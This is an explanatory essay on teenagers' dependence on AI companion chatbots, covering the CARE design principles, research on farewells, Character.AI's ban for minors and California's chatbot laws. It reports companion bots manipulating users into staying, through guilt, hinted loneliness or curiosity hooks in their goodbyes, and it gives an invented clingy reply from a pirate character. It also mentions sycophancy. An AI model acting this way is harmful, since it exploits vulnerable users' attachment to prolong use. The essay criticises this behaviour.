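None of these Reddit studies can establish how many teenagers depend on chatbots. Surveys of representative samples are better suited to that. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (Zhu, 2026) compiles national figures, but they measure use rather than dependence. In the United States, 64 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 use chatbots, and about three in ten use them daily. Sixteen percent use them for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. In a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, an organisation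 that studies children's use of media, 86 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds had used some form of AI, and nearly a quarter used it daily.

The daily-use figures don't distinguish a teenager who checks their maths homework with a chatbot every evening from one who can't sleep without talking to a character. Dependence could also extend beyond the 12 percent who seek emotional support, since many of the self-described addicts in the *AI Genie* study used chatbots for roleplay.

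Zhu also analysed posts about AI on r/teenagers, the larger of the two teen forums that Berkane and colleagues used. Between January 2023 and July 2026, the number of these posts grew, but the odds that a post was mainly about companionship fell by about 13 percent a year. Teenagers may have become less interested in AI companions, or they may just have posted more about deepfakes and jobs. Measuring dependence would require surveying teenagers about whether they had tried to stop using AI companions, whether they had succeeded, and what harm their use had done them.

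## The CARE design principles and the evidence on leaving a chatbot

In the CHI version of their study, Namvarpour and colleagues turn their findings into advice for people who build chatbots. They call it CARE, for Comprehensive Needs, Attachment-awareness, Respectful Empathy and Ease of Exit. They did not build a chatbot on these principles or test whether one would leave teenagers less dependent, so the case for CARE rests on the 318 posts and earlier research.

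Much of that research is on attachment-informed design and disengagement. Attachment-informed design starts from the needs behind people's behavior, such as safety and connection, and recognizes that some people's relationships are harmful. It also favors helping people without calling the help a mental health intervention, since stigma puts many off. Disengagement research looks at how people stop using a product, especially how stopping feels and how much control they have over it. A player who closes a game after finishing a level is likely to feel fine about stopping, unlike one whose parent pulls out the plug.

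### The four principles

Comprehensive Needs means planning for all the needs people will bring to a chatbot, not only those the company built it to meet. Character.AI's website described the service as "interactive entertainment", but the posts mentioned emotional support far more often than fun. Blake and colleagues also found that young users on Discord used characters to regulate their emotions and work out their identities, as well as to play. People find other uses even for a chatbot that takes food orders; one customer asked Taco Bell's for 18,000 water bottles.

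A designer following this principle would test a pirate character with messages from a grieving 14-year-old as well as questions about treasure. The researchers also recommend using software to detect risky conversations and involving teenagers and mental health professionals from the start. But better emotional support also gives lonely teenagers more reason to keep using the chatbot, and detecting risk means monitoring conversations that many teenagers value for their privacy.

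Under the attachment-awareness principle, designers should not assume that every user has a loving family to go back to. Some of the teenagers had made parental characters because their own parents were absent or unkind. The researchers argue that answering these teenagers' attempts at closeness with a stock refusal may leave them more isolated. The researchers still want designers to deal with immediate risks such as self-harm.

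Acceptance is hard to tell from encouragement. In their September 2026 study, Namvarpour and colleagues tell designers to distinguish attention that serves the user from attention that mainly prolongs use, but the same caring message could do both. For example, an endlessly patient father character might help a teenager through a bad month, or might make seeing the school counselor seem not worth the trouble.

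Respectful Empathy means being supportive without pretending to be human. The researchers suggest pointing to what the user has done, for example telling a student that sticking with a hard assignment shows persistence. Saying "I'm so proud of you" would claim a feeling the software doesn't have. The principle seems right, but it won't help users who already know the software has no feelings, and it is hard to combine with roleplay, because a character who keeps mentioning that it is software ruins the story.

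Ease of Exit is the most concrete principle, and responds to teenagers who wanted to stop and couldn't. The researchers propose:

- natural stopping points, and a way to save the conversation
- casual prompts to see friends or do something offline
- usage tracking and emotional check-ins
- limits that users choose for themselves
- optional peer support, such as anonymous groups.

Razi told Drexel University that users should be able to leave "without a sense of abruptness or finality". That is kind, but a saved conversation is easy to go back to, and a teenager who sets a limit can probably lift it later.

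### Saying goodnight at 1 a.m.

An invented case shows how the principles fit together. A 15-year-old has been playing a pirate story with a chatbot since 10 p.m. At 1 a.m. she tells the captain that she has to sleep, though she still feels awful about an argument with her dad.

A reply meant to keep her chatting might be, "Already? I haven't told you who was in the lighthouse! It's so lonely here without you." She would have to stay to find out who was in the lighthouse, and she might feel responsible for the chatbot's loneliness, even though that loneliness isn't real.

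A reply that follows CARE might be: "Goodnight. That row sounded rough, and you still finished your chemistry revision. If it's bothering you tomorrow, it may help to tell someone you trust, at home or anywhere else. You can pick up the story at the lighthouse any time." It responds seriously to her distress in the middle of a pirate game and suggests talking to someone she trusts, who need not be a parent. It credits her for finishing her revision without claiming to love or miss her, and it doesn't end with a question.

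It also uses what she said earlier about her revision. The CARE principles support this kind of memory, and Namvarpour and colleagues cite a study in which users felt valued when a chatbot followed up on a health complaint. But they also list memory among the features that make it hard to separate overreliance from a relationship that feels authentic.

In the September 2026 study, Namvarpour and colleagues apply CARE to the three features that they think make a chatbot seem to give something back. Their table is condensed here.

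| Feature | Comprehensive Needs | Attachment-awareness | Respectful Empathy | Ease of Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent communication | Offer different kinds of support | Don't exploit vulnerability to prolong use | Be warm, and honest about being a machine | Let conversations end naturally |
| Relational continuity | Let users control what it remembers | Don't use memory to create dependency | Explain how memory shapes replies | Let users delete memories or leave without guilt |
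| Perceived subjectivity | Allow for different wishes about personality | Don't imply needs that the user must meet | Don't claim consciousness or real feelings | Show no jealousy or distress when the user leaves |

To address the problem of memory, the researchers propose letting users inspect, correct, delete and transfer what the chatbot has stored. This would help with privacy but may do less about attachment, because the users most attached to a character are probably the least willing to erase its memories. One user in the study kept reminding a forgetful character of their past together. The researchers acknowledge that giving users more ownership could deepen attachment or make a loss feel more personal.

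They also propose a "companion harness", a layer of software around the language model that would manage its memory and check replies before the user sees them. For example, it could catch the captain's plea about being lonely. They suggest testing it by comparing the same companion with and without the harness.

### What happens when people say goodbye

The best evidence on any part of CARE concerns farewells. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 11 to 23 percent of conversations across three datasets, and more often in long ones.

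The researchers then said goodbye 200 times to each of six companion apps and recorded the replies. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each chat and the goodbye came from a prepared list, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something.

Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies were manipulative. The share was 59 percent for PolyBuzz and 26.5 percent for Character.AI. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and produced none, so a companion chatbot doesn't have to behave this way.

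The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, which the researchers take as a sign that they are part of the apps' default behavior. They could still have arisen without anyone at Character.AI asking for them, because users write most of the characters there and language models learn from fiction, in which people often beg each other to stay. If that is the cause, clingy goodbyes can appear without a company adding them, and the company would have to remove them deliberately.

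To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. People who got the neutral reply stayed for another 16 seconds on average.

All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The most effective, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept them for 98 seconds, and they sent 3.6 more messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the neutral goodbye. The relative effect is large, though the extra time was short.

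Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained much of why people stayed. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave. Guilt made no measurable difference, but the participants were adults, aged 42 on average, who had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes. A teenager who has talked to the same character for months may feel much guiltier about leaving.

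Another of the experiments found that manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would abandon the app and criticize it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. This gives companies a commercial reason to be careful with them, but less reason to drop the curiosity hook, which kept people longest and provoked few complaints.

These results support the plain goodbye in Ease of Exit. They can't show that a plain goodbye reduces dependence, because De Freitas and colleagues measured what people did in the ten minutes after one farewell, not whether they returned the next night.

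The evidence for reminders and limits is more indirect. Namvarpour and colleagues base their case for gentle prompts on research into teenagers' social media use. Their case for saved conversations draws on video games, where players were less frustrated if they could save before leaving. Chatbots may be different because users may worry about hurting a chatbot's feelings, which isn't usually a concern when pausing a game. The September 2026 study still lists non-coercive pauses and farewells among the things to test.

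### Help from other users

Replies on Reddit offer some evidence for the peer support proposal. In their analysis of 973 comment threads, Namvarpour and colleagues found that teenagers who described excessive use or withdrawal tended to get practical advice, while those who had relapsed more often got reassurance and encouragement. That makes sense, because someone who has relapsed several times has probably heard the practical advice already.

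The researchers suggest that chatbot companies could support this kind of help while protecting privacy and not using it to increase engagement. Their analysis describes the replies but not what the teenagers did afterwards, so we can't tell from it which kind worked. If a support group were inside the app, a teenager trying to stay away would have to open the app to get help.

In a companion paper on the Reddit replies, *Who is Responsible for Teens’ AI Companion Overreliance?*, Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues (2026) found that commenters who discussed responsibility often assigned it to parents and companies instead of the teenagers. Commenters disagreed about restrictions, which some saw as a threat to teenagers' autonomy.

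### When the company closes the door

In November 2025 Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s. The company said it was responding to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, it called the change "the right thing to do", given the questions people had raised about how teenagers should use the technology.

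Namvarpour and colleagues object that taking a companion away suddenly can cause shock and grief. They cite reports of distressed teenagers, warnings from experts, and posts they collected from people mourning deleted characters. This evidence gives good reason to expect that some teenagers suffered, but it doesn't measure how many did or for how long.

Calling the cutoff "sudden" is also a little unfair. Fortune (2025) reported that the company gave almost four weeks' notice, during which it limited teenagers to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit. Teenagers could still read their old chats afterwards, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. CARE's supporters should like both the notice and the saved conversations, although the company didn't give the teenagers a choice.

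A ban can be defended on grounds other than addiction. ParentsTogether, a parents' campaign group, points to lawsuits over the platform's alleged role in children's deaths and sexual exploitation. Making the platform easy to leave does little to prevent such harm. The objection about grief also applies only to teenagers who are already attached to a companion, so a company could turn away new 13-year-old users at once and give existing ones longer to leave.

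Seventeen posts credit stricter filters with ending someone's use, nearly as many as credit new social interactions. These posts show that making a chatbot worse can get some teenagers to stop using it, but the researchers say the filters drove these users away without meeting the needs that had brought them to the chatbot.

Whether the ban helped depends on what teenagers did next, and neither of the two main Drexel studies followed those who lost access. Some may have slept better, while others may have moved to another app or lied about their age. Child-safety advocates welcomed the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about age checks. Users can also build a replacement, as one person in the September 2026 study did with an AI coding tool because they couldn't bear to wait for a service to come back.

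### California's rules

California has mostly tried to make companion chatbots safer for minors without banning them. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors, but he signed another, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. An official analysis of a later bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), sets out what SB 243 requires. Three of its rules overlap with CARE:

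- Companies must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, which fits Respectful Empathy.
- They must remind those minors at least every three hours to take a break, which fits Ease of Exit.
- They must have a procedure for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. This fits Comprehensive Needs, because it applies even if the company only meant to provide entertainment.

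The break reminder is weak. The 15-year-old who started her pirate story at 10 p.m. might not see one until 1 a.m. Blake and colleagues cite estimates that people use Character.AI for an average of 75 minutes to about two hours a day, so a typical user might never see one. The reminder is also closer to the blunt notification that the Drexel researchers advise against than to a natural stopping point. None of the duties in the committee's summary would stop a character from begging a user to stay.

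In September 2026 Newsom signed a stronger law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. SB 243's rules for minors apply only when a company knows a user's age. Under the new law, companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

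The bill came closer to Attachment-awareness than SB 243 had. In April, the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) said the bill would require measures against isolation and sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of flattering and agreeing with its users).

Other parts of the law depart from CARE. It imposes time limits on minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The Drexel researchers prefer limits that teenagers choose, and they warn designers not to assume that every parent is supportive. An alert could save a teenager's life, but some of those who wrote the 318 posts were using the chatbot to get away from the parents who would receive it.
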